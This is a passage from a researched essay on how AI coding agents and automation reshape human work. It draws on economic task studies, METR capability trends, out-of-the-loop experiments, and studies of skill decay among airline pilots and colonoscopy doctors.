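OpenAI, which builds such agents, reports in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that its researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once. The company says it now has an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

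Important decisions are among the most interesting steps an agent could leave to people, and OpenAI has an obvious reason to emphasise that people make them. Running several sessions at once must also involve a lot of switching between them, answering questions and working out what each agent has done. The developers in the 2025 interviews mostly gave agents small tasks, so their habits may not be a good guide to this way of working.

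### Leftovers that need less expertise

Autor and Thompson studied 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018 and found that automation can remove either the simple work or the expert work, although software engineers' accounts could leave the impression that it always removes the simple work.

Autor and Thompson treat an occupation as a bundle of expert tasks, which need training that most people lack, and supporting tasks, which almost anyone could do. They assume that each worker must be able to do every task that isn't automated. If automation removes the simpler tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise on average, so fewer people qualify for it and those who do can earn more. If automation removes the expert tasks, people with less training can do the job, so pay falls and employment rises. The same task can be simple for one occupation and expert for another, so the effect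 of automating it depends on the occupation's other tasks.

To test this, Autor and Thompson needed a measure of expertise that did not rely on anyone's opinion of a task, so they used the words in official job descriptions. Specialised words are uncommon in ordinary writing and usually appear in writing about one subject. "Escrow", for example, seldom comes up outside property and finance. They scored words on this basis, using a guide to word frequencies that teachers use, and then scored each task by the words in its description. The resulting scores for occupations predicted their pay, which is some evidence that the measure captures a scarce kind of knowledge.

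Autor and Thompson then compared the US government's job descriptions from 1977 with those from 2018. The two catalogues seldom describe a task in the same words, so software converted each description into a set of numbers representing its meaning. They treated an old and a new description as the same task if their numbers were close enough. This let them sort each occupation's tasks into those lost, kept or gained, and compare the changes with the occupation's pay and employment.

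Accounting clerks and inventory clerks illustrate the two outcomes. Both did a lot of routine work that computers could take over. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problems that needed specialised knowledge. Inventory clerks lost relatively expert tasks, such as noticing when an item's price was below the government's support price, and kept counting, stocking and weighing.

| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
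|---|---|---|
| Tasks mainly lost | Simpler ones | More expert ones |
| Jobs, 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| Jobs, 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
| Typical hourly pay, 1980 | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Typical hourly pay, 2018 | $18.17 | $12.43 |

Inventory clerks earned more than accounting clerks in 1980 but about a third less by 2018. These pay figures are adjusted for inflation.

Across the 303 occupations, pay tended to rise and employment to fall when an occupation lost simple tasks or gained expert ones. When it gained simple tasks or lost expert ones, the opposite tended to happen. Separately, employment tended to rise and fall with the number of tasks, whatever level of expertise they required. An occupation can therefore lose jobs because it has fewer tasks, even while the remaining work becomes more specialised and better paid.

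Two clerical occupations can't prove the theory, since many other things happened to them over 38 years. The growth of warehousing alone might have created many jobs for inventory clerks. Autor and Thompson also acknowledge that accounting jobs may have declined because more productive clerks had already met the demand for their work. But the pattern across all the occupations is harder to attribute to other causes. It also explains why computers reduced employment in routine jobs without consistently reducing pay, which had puzzled economists. If routine tasks were the expert part of some jobs and the simple part of others, there was no reason for pay to move in the same direction in all of them.

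Their measure concerns training, but a task that needs little training can still be exhausting, such as watching a screen all night. Wages also don't indicate whether a step becomes harder to do well once the easy steps are gone.

An agent that writes code takes over what used to be the expert part of many programming jobs. The programmer then resembles the inventory clerk if the remaining work is mostly approvals and supplying access, or the accounting clerk if it is mostly diagnosis and deciding what to build. The invoice job included both kinds of work. Much depends on whether these tasks stay bundled in one job, because a company could give the approvals to lower-paid staff and send the strange failures to a few specialists, splitting the programmer's old job into an easier one and a harder one.

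### The boundary moves

The steps left to people change over time, because agents keep taking on more of them. The non-profit METR measures the length of tasks AI models can complete by how long those tasks take skilled people. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that public models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. Among new, harder tasks with checkable answers, the best models succeed about half the time at those that take a person up to 27 hours, and this length is doubling about every 3.6 months.

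As recently as 2025, a comparison that Margondai and colleagues cite found that people scored twice as high as AI agents on research tasks when both had 32 hours, though the agents beat experts when the limit was two hours. The tests differ, so the figures don't form a single trend, but it no longer seems safe to assume that long tasks will be left to people.

If an agent succeeds at half the tasks within its range, people still have to find out which ones failed and do those, along with the tasks beyond its range. Margondai and colleagues report one analysis of METR's older data in which the tasks that models completed 80% of the time were only about a quarter as long as those they completed half the time.

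Agents do less well on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tests. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers improve models partly by rewarding correct answers, which is difficult when nobody can quickly tell which answers are correct. METR still found the models improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

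Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) tested, separately from coding, the choice of what experiment to run next, which might seem to be another of these judgements. An AI agent wrote the code and ran the experiments on eight AI research problems, while either a human expert or another model decided what to try and what to conclude from the results. This is much like the division of labour that leaves people with the thinking. At least two of the 24 experts attempted each problem, without AI help for their decisions, and the best human attempt was the standard.

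The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, so it typically reached the same score with less than half the computing time. This estimate is rough because it rests on only eight problems, and its 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The model also cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the models' final results has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of speeding up.

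So a model did better than experts at a job that people often expect to keep. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and clear scores. They also gave everyone the problem to solve, so the results are about investigating a question and don't show who is better at choosing one.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with the work of human researchers in the same areas, and finds that the proposals match human papers much less well than one would hope. The mismatch is mainly in concrete approaches and research plans, while the agents come closer to people on which problems matter and why. This fits poorly with the common idea that people will set the direction and agents will work out the details. However, a plan unlike those in human papers might turn out to be better. TasteVal measured how well the plans worked, which is stronger evidence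 where it is available.

Even within one company, the steps that agents do well do not form a neat group. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports figures that OpenAI published in November. Without help, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They did well at checking on training runs, the long computations that produce a model, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs a finished model. Agents are good at monitoring here, while people still have to write some of the difficult code, which is nearly the reverse of Bainbridge's control room. This division of work is also closer to what Fitts and colleagues recommended in 1951, though OpenAI seems to have arrived at it because of what agents are good at.

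Lists of what people do better than AI quickly go out of date. Margondai and colleagues include unfamiliar problems among the lasting human advantages, partly because AI systems scored under 5% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2 when it came out in 2025. By November 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the test, had verified a score of 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A company that had trained its staff to specialise in the steps agents left to people in 2025 would have prepared them partly for work that agents now do.

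An agent can take over a diagnosis as soon as it gets the diagnosis right, but a permission step stays with people until somebody decides to stop requiring approval. A good record may persuade a company to drop the requirement, but it may also make the company more careful, since a more capable agent can do more with the same access to the customer database.

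## Does taking away the easy steps make the remaining steps harder?

Bainbridge wrote that automation can make the difficult parts of an operator's task more difficult by taking away the easy parts. This could mean that a person's average step gets harder because the easy steps no longer bring the average down. It could also mean that the same step takes more effort than it did when the person also did the easy ones. For example, if a hospital sends patients with minor injuries to a clinic, its average patient will be sicker, even though nobody's health has changed. If the hospital also loses some patients' notes in the move, those patients become harder to treat.

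Suppose a job has eight easy steps of five minutes each and two hard steps of 30 minutes each, for a total of 100 minutes. If an agent takes over the easy steps, the person has 60 minutes of work left. The person's average step rises from 10 minutes to 30, although neither hard step has changed. But the person may need extra time at the start of each hard step to find out what the agent did.

| | Easy steps | Hard steps | Total for the person | Average step |
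|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person does everything | 40 min | 60 min | 100 min | 10 min |
| Agent does the easy steps | 0 | 60 min | 60 min | 30 min |
| Each hard step also needs 10 minutes of catching up | 0 | 80 min | 80 min | 40 min |
| Each hard step also needs 20 minutes of catching up | 0 | 100 min | 100 min | 50 min |

If catching up takes 20 minutes per hard step, the agent saves the person no time. The person saves time only if all the catching up takes less time than the easy steps used to. A job with 16 easy steps would break even at 40 minutes of catching up per hard step, and a job with two easy steps would break even at only five. Any time spent checking the agent's work would lower these limits.

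A higher average can cause trouble even if no step has changed. A manager who sees the average step taking three times as long may think the staff have slowed down. And if the company fills the freed time with more jobs of the same kind, the day gets harder. A person who used to finish three jobs in 300 minutes, with six hard steps and 24 easy ones, now finishes five, with ten hard steps and no easy ones. The company could solve this by assigning fewer jobs, but that would not be enough if the hard steps themselves had become harder.

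The same step might become harder, likely because the person has lost the context, is reviewing work instead of producing it, keeps getting interrupted, or has no light work in which to recover.

### Losing the context

Experiments on the out-of-the-loop problem come closest to testing the effect of lost context, because participants do the same task by hand after different amounts of automation. Researchers usually also measure situation awareness, which is what a person notices and understands about a situation and expects to happen next. It resembles the picture of the process that Bainbridge thought operators built up in their "working storage".

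A 1995 experiment used an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts, to automate a navigation task. When the program failed, people who had been relying on it took longer to make decisions, and this delay was associated with low situation awareness. The researchers thought the most likely cause was that people had been passively receiving information instead of working things out themselves.

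Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, compared ten levels of automation using a game-like computer task. Boxes of different colours and sizes moved towards the centre of a screen, and 30 students had to eliminate them before they arrived. Nobody could eliminate every box, so the students needed a strategy. They missed the most boxes when they did everything by hand, and eliminated the most when they chose the strategy and the computer helped carry it out.

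Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, stopped the automation three times during some rounds, for a minute each time, and the students had to play by hand. They report that having the computer carry out the actions worked best, but only while the automation was running. After a failure, people recovered less well if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves.

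In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. They had found it in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The experiments measured performance in very different ways, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by performance and calculated how closely the ranking followed the degree of automation. A correlation of +1 would mean that performance always improved with more automation, and −1 that it always got worse.

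The average correlation between the degree of automation and people's performance was +0.51 across 16 experiments while the automation worked, and −0.34 across nine when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand. Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased, with a correlation of −0.29. Reported workload fell slightly on average, but it rose in two of the 12 experiments that measured it.

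The −0.34 correlation is the best evidence here that the same step gets harder, since everyone ended up doing the same task by hand. But it is modest, and three of the nine experiments found no effect. It also measures how consistently performance fell rather than how far, so it doesn't show how many minutes catching up would take. Most of the experiments used students.

The researchers found a much steeper drop when automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. The correlation for taking over in those experiments was −0.90, though this figure seems to come from only two experiments. They suggest, plausibly, that people who still have to choose the next action keep track of the situation in order to do so. In the invoice job, the agent chose nearly every action between the request and the failed test.

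### The same question in a control room

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the trade-off among professionals and did not find it. Licensed crews worked through realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power station, either by hand or with software that automated varying amounts of the procedure. The crews' situation awareness increased with more automation, but the expected effects on workload and performance during a failure did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning had already argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so researchers cannot predict performance in a power station from laboratory data.

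Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test. A valve in the plant failed, but the software that helped the crews with their procedures kept working. The study also had no measure of routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine performance and performance during failures. Its measure of situation awareness was based on operators' ratings of how important various readings were, which an experienced operator might know without knowing their current values. The operators' own ratings of their awareness did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop. The study had only eight crews, which may have been too few to detect a difference.

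These objections seem strong enough to leave the question open. Wickens and colleagues also describe it as open, and they admit that their meta-analysis included few studies of professionals doing realistic work.

The working software is a flaw in a test of the lumberjack effect, but it makes the study more relevant to AI agents. When the invoice test failed, the agent was still working, so the programmer could ask it which files it had read and what it had tried. The laboratory experiments studied people whose automation had stopped completely, so they may exaggerate the difficulty for someone who can question an agent. But the nuclear crews were following a procedure as it unfolded, whereas the programmer saw none of the code being written. An agent's account of its own work may also be wrong, especially when it has misunderstood the problem.

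### Reviewing instead of producing

*Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on why people sometimes get less done with generative AI, and gives four causes. People evaluate work they would once have produced themselves. New tasks, such as writing prompts, disrupt their familiar way of working. AI suggestions interrupt them. Automation also tends to make easy tasks easier and hard tasks harder, which researchers in older fields call clumsy automation. The review contains no new data, and the evidence for these causes varies a good deal.

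Some of the best evidence concerns the move from producing work to evaluating it. In an experiment by Vaithilingam and colleagues, which Simkute and colleagues describe, programmers used either GitHub Copilot or an ordinary autocomplete tool. Those with Copilot failed to finish their tasks more often, and those who finished were no faster. Copilot users said they couldn't use their intuition about where a bug might be, and some rewrote the generated code or abandoned it. In another study, by Weisz and colleagues, programmers reported more frustration and mental demand when they saw several AI translations of the same code.

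The students in Kaber and Endsley's game had a similar problem. They dealt with fewer boxes when they worked out a strategy with the computer than when they worked one out alone. Kaber and Endsley thought the students might have been overloaded. So a machine's suggestions can slow people down even when there is no code to read.

Having to review more doesn't by itself mean that any step has become harder, because reviewing code and writing it are different steps. Someone who used to write for 30 minutes and now reviews for 20 has saved time, even if they enjoy it less. But they would have had to debug the code either way, so that step has become harder if it takes longer because they didn't write the code. The programmers in Vaithilingam's experiment described this problem.

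Programmers have always had to debug each other's code, but Simkute and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI adds difficulties of its own. It can introduce subtle bugs that a person writing the code by hand would not, and users may be unable to tell whether a mistake is theirs or the system's. This research dates from when assistants mostly completed a few lines at a time. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but they write far more of the code, so a programmer who has to find a bug has more unfamiliar code to search.

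Most of the evidence about disrupted ways of working comes from interviews and observation. Manufacturing designers using an AI tool had to specify what they wanted at the start, when they would normally have worked it out step by step. For some of them, the thinking they usually did during the easy early steps became a separate, hard step. A firmer result is that advertising copywriters, both experts and beginners, produced worse text when AI wrote most of it than when AI only gave them feedback.

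Simkute and colleagues are least convincing when they argue that AI makes hard tasks harder. Several of the studies they cite found only that AI helps more with easy tasks. Choi and Schwarcz, for example, found that it helped with simple legal analysis but did poorly at complex reasoning. The hard tasks then seem harder by comparison, but a lawyer could ignore the AI and do them as before. The copywriters and some of the Copilot users are better evidence, because they did worse than people who had less help from AI.

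### Interruptions

Programmers using early versions of Copilot complained that its suggestions broke their train of thought, and some turned it off. According to Barke and colleagues (cited by Simkute and colleagues), long suggestions were most distracting to programmers who already knew what they wanted to write and more useful to those exploring a new problem. More general experiments on interruptions support the complaints. People find it harder to resume a task after a long or complicated interruption, and they respond faster to an interruption that comes at a natural break in the task.

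Agents interrupt people differently, because someone who has handed a job to an agent is probably working on something else when it stops and asks for permission. In the invoice job, the programmer took seconds to click "approve" but then had to return to whatever they had been thinking about. If that took five minutes each time, the two approvals would use up ten of the 40 minutes saved in the example above.

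A designer could have the agent save its requests for the programmer's next break. The agent might then sit idle for an hour over a question that takes seconds to answer, which is hard to justify if the company bought the agent for speed. Standing permissions would avoid some of the delay.

People can also interrupt themselves by running several agents at once. *What if AI just makes us work harder?* (Harford, 2026) describes how ethnographers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied technology workers' use of generative AI. The workers kept several tasks going at the same time, which gave them a sense of "always juggling". If each task has its own context, a person may have to rebuild that context every time they switch, even if they knew it well an hour earlier.

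### Nothing easy in between

Easy work may also give people a rest. A programmer who spends ten minutes renaming files isn't solving anything difficult, and may keep thinking about a hard problem in the background. If an agent renames the files, the programmer goes straight to the next hard problem.

The Berkeley workers' experience fits this idea. AI made tasks so easy to start that they slipped small pieces of work into their breaks. While prompting and experimenting, they felt capable and had a sense of momentum. But when they looked back on their work overall, some felt busier and more stretched, or found it hard to switch off. These reports describe how people felt and don't measure mental load, so they can't show whether a particular step had become harder. The workers had also chosen to take on more and to work longer hours.

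Harford points out that economic theory doesn't predict whether people will rest when they become more productive. A freelance programmer who can do ten hours' work in two could take the rest of the day off, but each extra hour now earns much more, which is a reason to keep working. An employee may worry that the company will keep only its most productive programmers. A company could change much of this through its workload and its rules about breaks, because none of it comes from the steps themselves.

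The timing of the saved effort also matters. Simkute and colleagues describe research on pilots whose autopilot reduced effort during straight flight, which was already easy. It added work during landing, one of the busiest parts of the flight, because the pilots had to reprogram it while also handling communications and landing procedures. An average over the whole flight could show an improvement even though landing had become harder.

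Office work has busy periods too. An agent might save an accounts clerk 40 minutes on each of several quiet days, but on the afternoon before the books close, the clerk might spend an extra 20 minutes working out how the agent sorted some payments. The clerk has saved time overall, but cannot move any of it to that afternoon.

### More time for the hard steps

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) gives a reason to expect the opposite result. It models a job in which every step has to go well for the result to be any good. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* (Imas) illustrates this with a cook who follows most of a recipe and a drummer who is mostly on the beat. Such models go back to a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer and are called O-ring models after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

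In the model, the quality of the whole job is the quality of all its steps multiplied together. A worker divides a fixed amount of time among the steps, so when a machine takes over some of them, the worker can spend more time on the others. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism.

Suppose the person doing the 100-minute job has a 99% chance of getting each of the eight easy steps right and an 80% chance of getting each of the two hard steps right. If mistakes are independent, the chance that the whole job is right is 0.99⁸ × 0.8², or about 59%. Now suppose an agent does the easy steps equally well, and the person uses the freed 40 minutes to spend 50 minutes on each hard step instead of 30. If the extra time raises the chance of getting each hard step right to 90%, the chance for the whole job rises to about 75%, even though the hard steps themselves are no easier.

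The agent has to be good at the easy steps, though. If it gets each one right only 95% of the time, the chance of getting the whole job right falls to about 54%, even though the person does the hard steps better than before. The break-even point in this example is about 96%. Over eight easy steps, a small error rate on each can outweigh the benefit of extra time for the hard ones.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that nobody can work out the effects of automation by considering each task separately, because automating one task changes the benefit of automating others. Hollnagel and Dekker also reject treating tasks separately, but they emphasise the trouble that interactions between steps can cause. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, these interactions can also help the worker. A person's hard step is worth more when nothing else in the job spoils the result, so income from work can rise when machines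 take over only part of a job. Gans and Goldfarb also find that automating several tasks together can make sense even when automating them gradually would not.

Under other assumptions, more AI help can reduce what people produce. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, model people who choose how much effort to put in when they have AI help. Output can fall either because the AI is unreliable or because people's skills change over time. These models show how each outcome could happen, but a company can't use them to predict which one will occur without measuring how reliable its agents are and how people respond to them.

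The focus mechanism also works only if extra time improves work on the hard step. That seems likely for a contract that needs careful reading. It is less certain for the invoice job, where the programmer was missing a piece of company history. Spending fifty minutes on the failed test instead of thirty might not have helped, but five minutes with the colleague who chose the old date format could have solved the problem.

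### What would settle it

The arguments about lost context and about focus both concern what happens to the 40 minutes the agent saves. If the person needs 20 minutes to catch up for each hard step, no extra time is left for doing the steps better. If catching up takes five minutes, each hard step still gets 15 extra minutes. If a manager fills the 40 minutes with another job, the person loses the chance to focus but still has to catch up.

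A fairly simple experiment could separate these effects. Researchers could give programmers the same job, which has two hard steps, and randomly assign each person to do all of it or to take over after an agent has done the easy steps. Half of the people with an agent could keep the time it saves, while the other half get a second job. The researchers would record how long each person took to start making progress on each hard step, how long the step took in total, and how many mistakes were left at the end.

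If focus matters most, the people who kept the saved time should make fewer mistakes than those who did everything themselves. If lost context matters most, they should make more mistakes despite the extra time. If only the people with a second job do worse, the main problem is the company's schedule. Comparing hard steps at different times of day would help identify the effect of having no light work. Tiredness should build up over the day, while lost context should be a problem from the first hard step.

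The researchers would also need some jobs in which the easy steps give no useful information about the hard ones. Having an agent format a report should do little harm to the person who writes its conclusions, but having it read the source documents might do a lot. If the effects ran in opposite directions, an average over both kinds of job could be close to zero even though the effect in each was large.

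## Do experienced people keep skills they seldom use?

Someone who has lost track of what an agent did can usually catch up by reading its work for an hour, but a lost skill takes longer to recover. If agents fix nearly every failed test for two years, the programmer in the invoice job may become worse at diagnosing failures, even with every file open and no deadline. Bainbridge expected people to lose skills they don't use, and researchers have since looked for this skill decay in pilots and doctors.

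### How fast unused skills fade

Psychologists first studied the question by testing themselves. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, describes one psychologist who practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years and then retrained for 11 days. Another tested his typing after 25 years without practice and again after 50, when he was over 80. People in these early studies were usually below their old level when they resumed, but relearned the skill faster than they had first learned it.

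In 1998, Arthur and colleagues combined 189 results on skill loss from 53 articles. They measured the loss in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's scores normally vary. Tatel reports that people lost almost nothing (0.01) after less than a day without using a skill, and 1.40 standard deviations after a year or more. An average person who lost 1.40 would score about as well as the eighth-worst of 100 people just after training. Losses were larger on cognitive tasks (1.15), such as solving problems and making decisions, than on physical ones (0.75).

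These averages should be treated with some caution. Half of the results came from gaps of a week or less, and only 2% from gaps of more than a year. The cognitive tasks included memorising nonsense syllables, which has little to do with real work. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis limited to workplace-relevant research, found a smaller average loss of 0.38 and no clear linear relationship between the loss and the length of the gap.

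The largest analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers 1,344 results from 457 reports, and more of its studies tested people after months or years without practice. People who did not use a skill lost half of what they had gained in training after about 6.5 months when researchers measured accuracy, and about 13 months when they measured speed. Arthur and colleagues also found that accuracy faded more than speed. If that holds for office work, people returning to an old task might feel nearly as quick as before but make more mistakes. However, the 2025 analysis includes only skills that involve movement, so the best data on decay leave out most of what a programmer or an accountant does.

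Most of this research also concerns people who had recently learned a skill and then stopped using it. Tatel points out that trainees seldom practise enough for a skill to become automatic. A programmer with 15 years' experience has practised far more, and doesn't stop completely after starting to use agents, because somebody still has to read code and write requests. Both differences should slow the loss of skill, but we can't tell from the meta-analyses by how much.

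### Pilots who supervise an autopilot

Airline pilots are a closer comparison because they are experienced, work regularly, and spend much of a flight supervising automation that does what they once did by hand.

In a 1971 study, researchers trained pilots to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still handle the controls well but had become significantly worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of where they were. Casner, Geven and colleagues asked whether automation has the same effect on pilots who never stop flying in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). They put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 hours of experience, in a realistic simulator and switched off various aids.

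Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with the autopilot and its guidance display both off. Yet when the pilots flew an arrival that way, they left the assigned course only once in 48 opportunities. They strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in five of 48, compared with one of 48 on autopilot, a difference that was not statistically significant. Casner and colleagues concluded that hand-flying skills were mostly intact, but with so few pilots, the study could have missed a moderate loss.

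The pilots had much more trouble navigating without the flight computer, which normally tracks the aircraft's position and moves on to each new stage of the route. None had recently practised this. Fifteen could still tune the older radio equipment correctly, but four failed to set the final course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one made no error of this sort. They remembered how to use the equipment but often failed to check the chart and work out what came next.

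The researchers also disabled the system that warns of instrument faults and then introduced three faults.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| One heading indicator was wrong | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
| Every airspeed reading was wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

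Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many did not check the faulty reading against a working instrument. All five who ignored the other altimeters strayed from their altitude. During the airspeed fault, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times. Pilots who said they sometimes practised handling puzzling readings did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training covers only a few familiar failures.

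Nobody had given these pilots the same tests early in their careers, so the experiment can't prove that they had got worse. Perhaps a false altimeter reading confuses most pilots, however recently they have practised. The evidence that automation played a part comes from asking the pilots, about every two minutes, whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues think that whether pilots keep their skills depends on whether they mentally follow what the automation is doing or think about other things. But they measured mind-wandering during the same sessions as the tests, so the distracted pilots may have done worse only because they were paying less attention that day.

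If Casner and colleagues are right, supervising a task can maintain a skill when the supervisor does some of the thinking the task requires. Airlines expect pilots to roughly calculate for themselves where to begin a descent, as a check on the computer's answer. A programmer could practice similarly by guessing why a test failed before reading the agent's explanation. Reading the explanation first and finding it reasonable is probably much weaker practice.

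Other studies suggest that hand-flying suffers too. In *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009), 66 Boeing 737 pilots flew a difficult approach in a simulator, with one engine out, a crosswind and no autopilot. Their total flying hours had no significant relationship with how well they flew, but pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the previous month kept a steadier airspeed. The correlation between the number of approaches and the variation in speed was −0.44. Ebbatson tested dozens of measures, so a few of the weaker results are probably due to chance. An examiner judged 22% of the pilots tolerable but noticeably weak, although all of them had just passed the airline's annual check.

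Haslbeck and Hoermann found the same pattern in *Flying the Needles* (2016), which tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a precision approach flown by hand. The pilots formed four equal groups of captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul routes. Long-haul pilots made two or three landings a month, compared with 16 or 17 for short-haul pilots, and flew less accurately. Recent practice predicted performance significantly better than total experience or time since flight school did. Pilots were not randomly split between short-haul and long-haul routes, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

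These results are compatible with those of Casner and colleagues, who counted only errors large enough to matter in operation. The other two studies measured small deviations, which a rusty pilot can make while still flying safely on a normal day.

### From the cockpit to the office

Office work consists almost entirely of the kind of thinking that the 747 pilots did badly. Diagnosing the failed invoice test was in some ways like dealing with the faulty altimeter. The problem was easy to notice because the test failed, but it was difficult to compare the failure with other evidence, such as the dates on old invoices, and work out which explanation fitted. If the findings from the pilot studies also apply to programmers, those who leave debugging to agents will keep their typing speed but lose some of their ability to diagnose faults.

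The results on recent practice also suggest that a company shouldn't judge readiness by seniority. A developer with 20 years' experience who last traced a fault by hand a year ago might do worse than one with five years' experience who did it last week. Aviation and nuclear regulators require some recent practice for this reason, but offices that use agents typically have no such rule.

However, the invoice programmer had time that a pilot lacks. People relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, so an hour of clumsy debugging might restore much of what a programmer had lost. Debugging also relies heavily on understanding how programs work, and none of the studies of pilots shows how quickly people lose that kind of understanding.

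### Doctors who used AI for three months

The most discussed evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel on a video screen for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after the tool's introduction, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre while doctors got used to it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

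Before the tool arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, the figure was 22.4%, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

| Examinations without AI | Before (795 patients) | After (648 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with at least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% |
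| Adenomas found per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Adenomas found per patient who had any | 1.91 | 1.92 |
| Advanced adenomas found per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Patients with cancer found | 6 | 8 |

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the tool, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points to the workload. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the tool was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI, and busier doctors may look less carefully. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) notes that Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they do most of their searching. Those times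 might have shown whether the doctors were rushing.

The patients examined afterwards were also a little younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and 45% of them were men, up from 38%. Doctors find more adenomas in older patients and in men, so these changes would push the detection rate in opposite directions, and the researchers adjusted for both. Zhou still thinks other differences probably remain. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients, and it is unclear whether later patients were assigned to AI purely at random. Zhou adds that 19 doctors are too few to represent the profession, and that their detection rate was low to begin with (the American target is 35%).

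The last objection is that the other measures of detection did not fall significantly. Margondai and colleagues cite a critic, Ahmad, and call this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The objection is weak for the number of adenomas per examination, which fell by about a fifth, as the main measure did, but varies so much between patients that a study of this size can't rule out chance. Advanced adenomas are a better reason for doubt, because doctors found them as often as before. Doctors may have missed mainly the less dangerous growths, but about 50 advanced adenomas before and 40 afterwards are too few to be sure.

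Budzyń and colleagues concede in the paper that their design is open to selection bias and confounding, and they ask for better studies. Romańczyk told Fortune that the result was a surprise and that over-reliance on AI may partly explain it (Rogelberg, 2025). According to The Hospitalist, the researchers don't think doctors should avoid AI, and detection fell at all four centres, though by very different amounts. A fall at every centre makes a purely local cause less likely, but it doesn't rule out a heavier workload, since all four might have become busier.

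Even if the tool did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They were still doing nearly half of their examinations without AI, so they had plenty of practice. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, distinguish people whose competence has deteriorated from people who defer to an automated aid. A doctor who has come to expect a mark around each growth may search the screen less actively when the marks are missing. Zhou mentions an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the image when they had AI. Such a habit could form within weeks, and a reminder might correct it, whereas a lost skill needs retraining.

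A longer study, by Okumura and colleagues, found that doctors' detection without AI did not get worse after the tool arrived. It followed doctors for three years, using more than 4,700 colonoscopies matched so that the patients were similar. Doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved, both with the tool and without it. Those who had started with a lower rate neither improved significantly nor declined. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an October 2025 editorial in *Endoscopy*, warns that the study took place at a single centre and that some of the researchers had helped develop the AI system.

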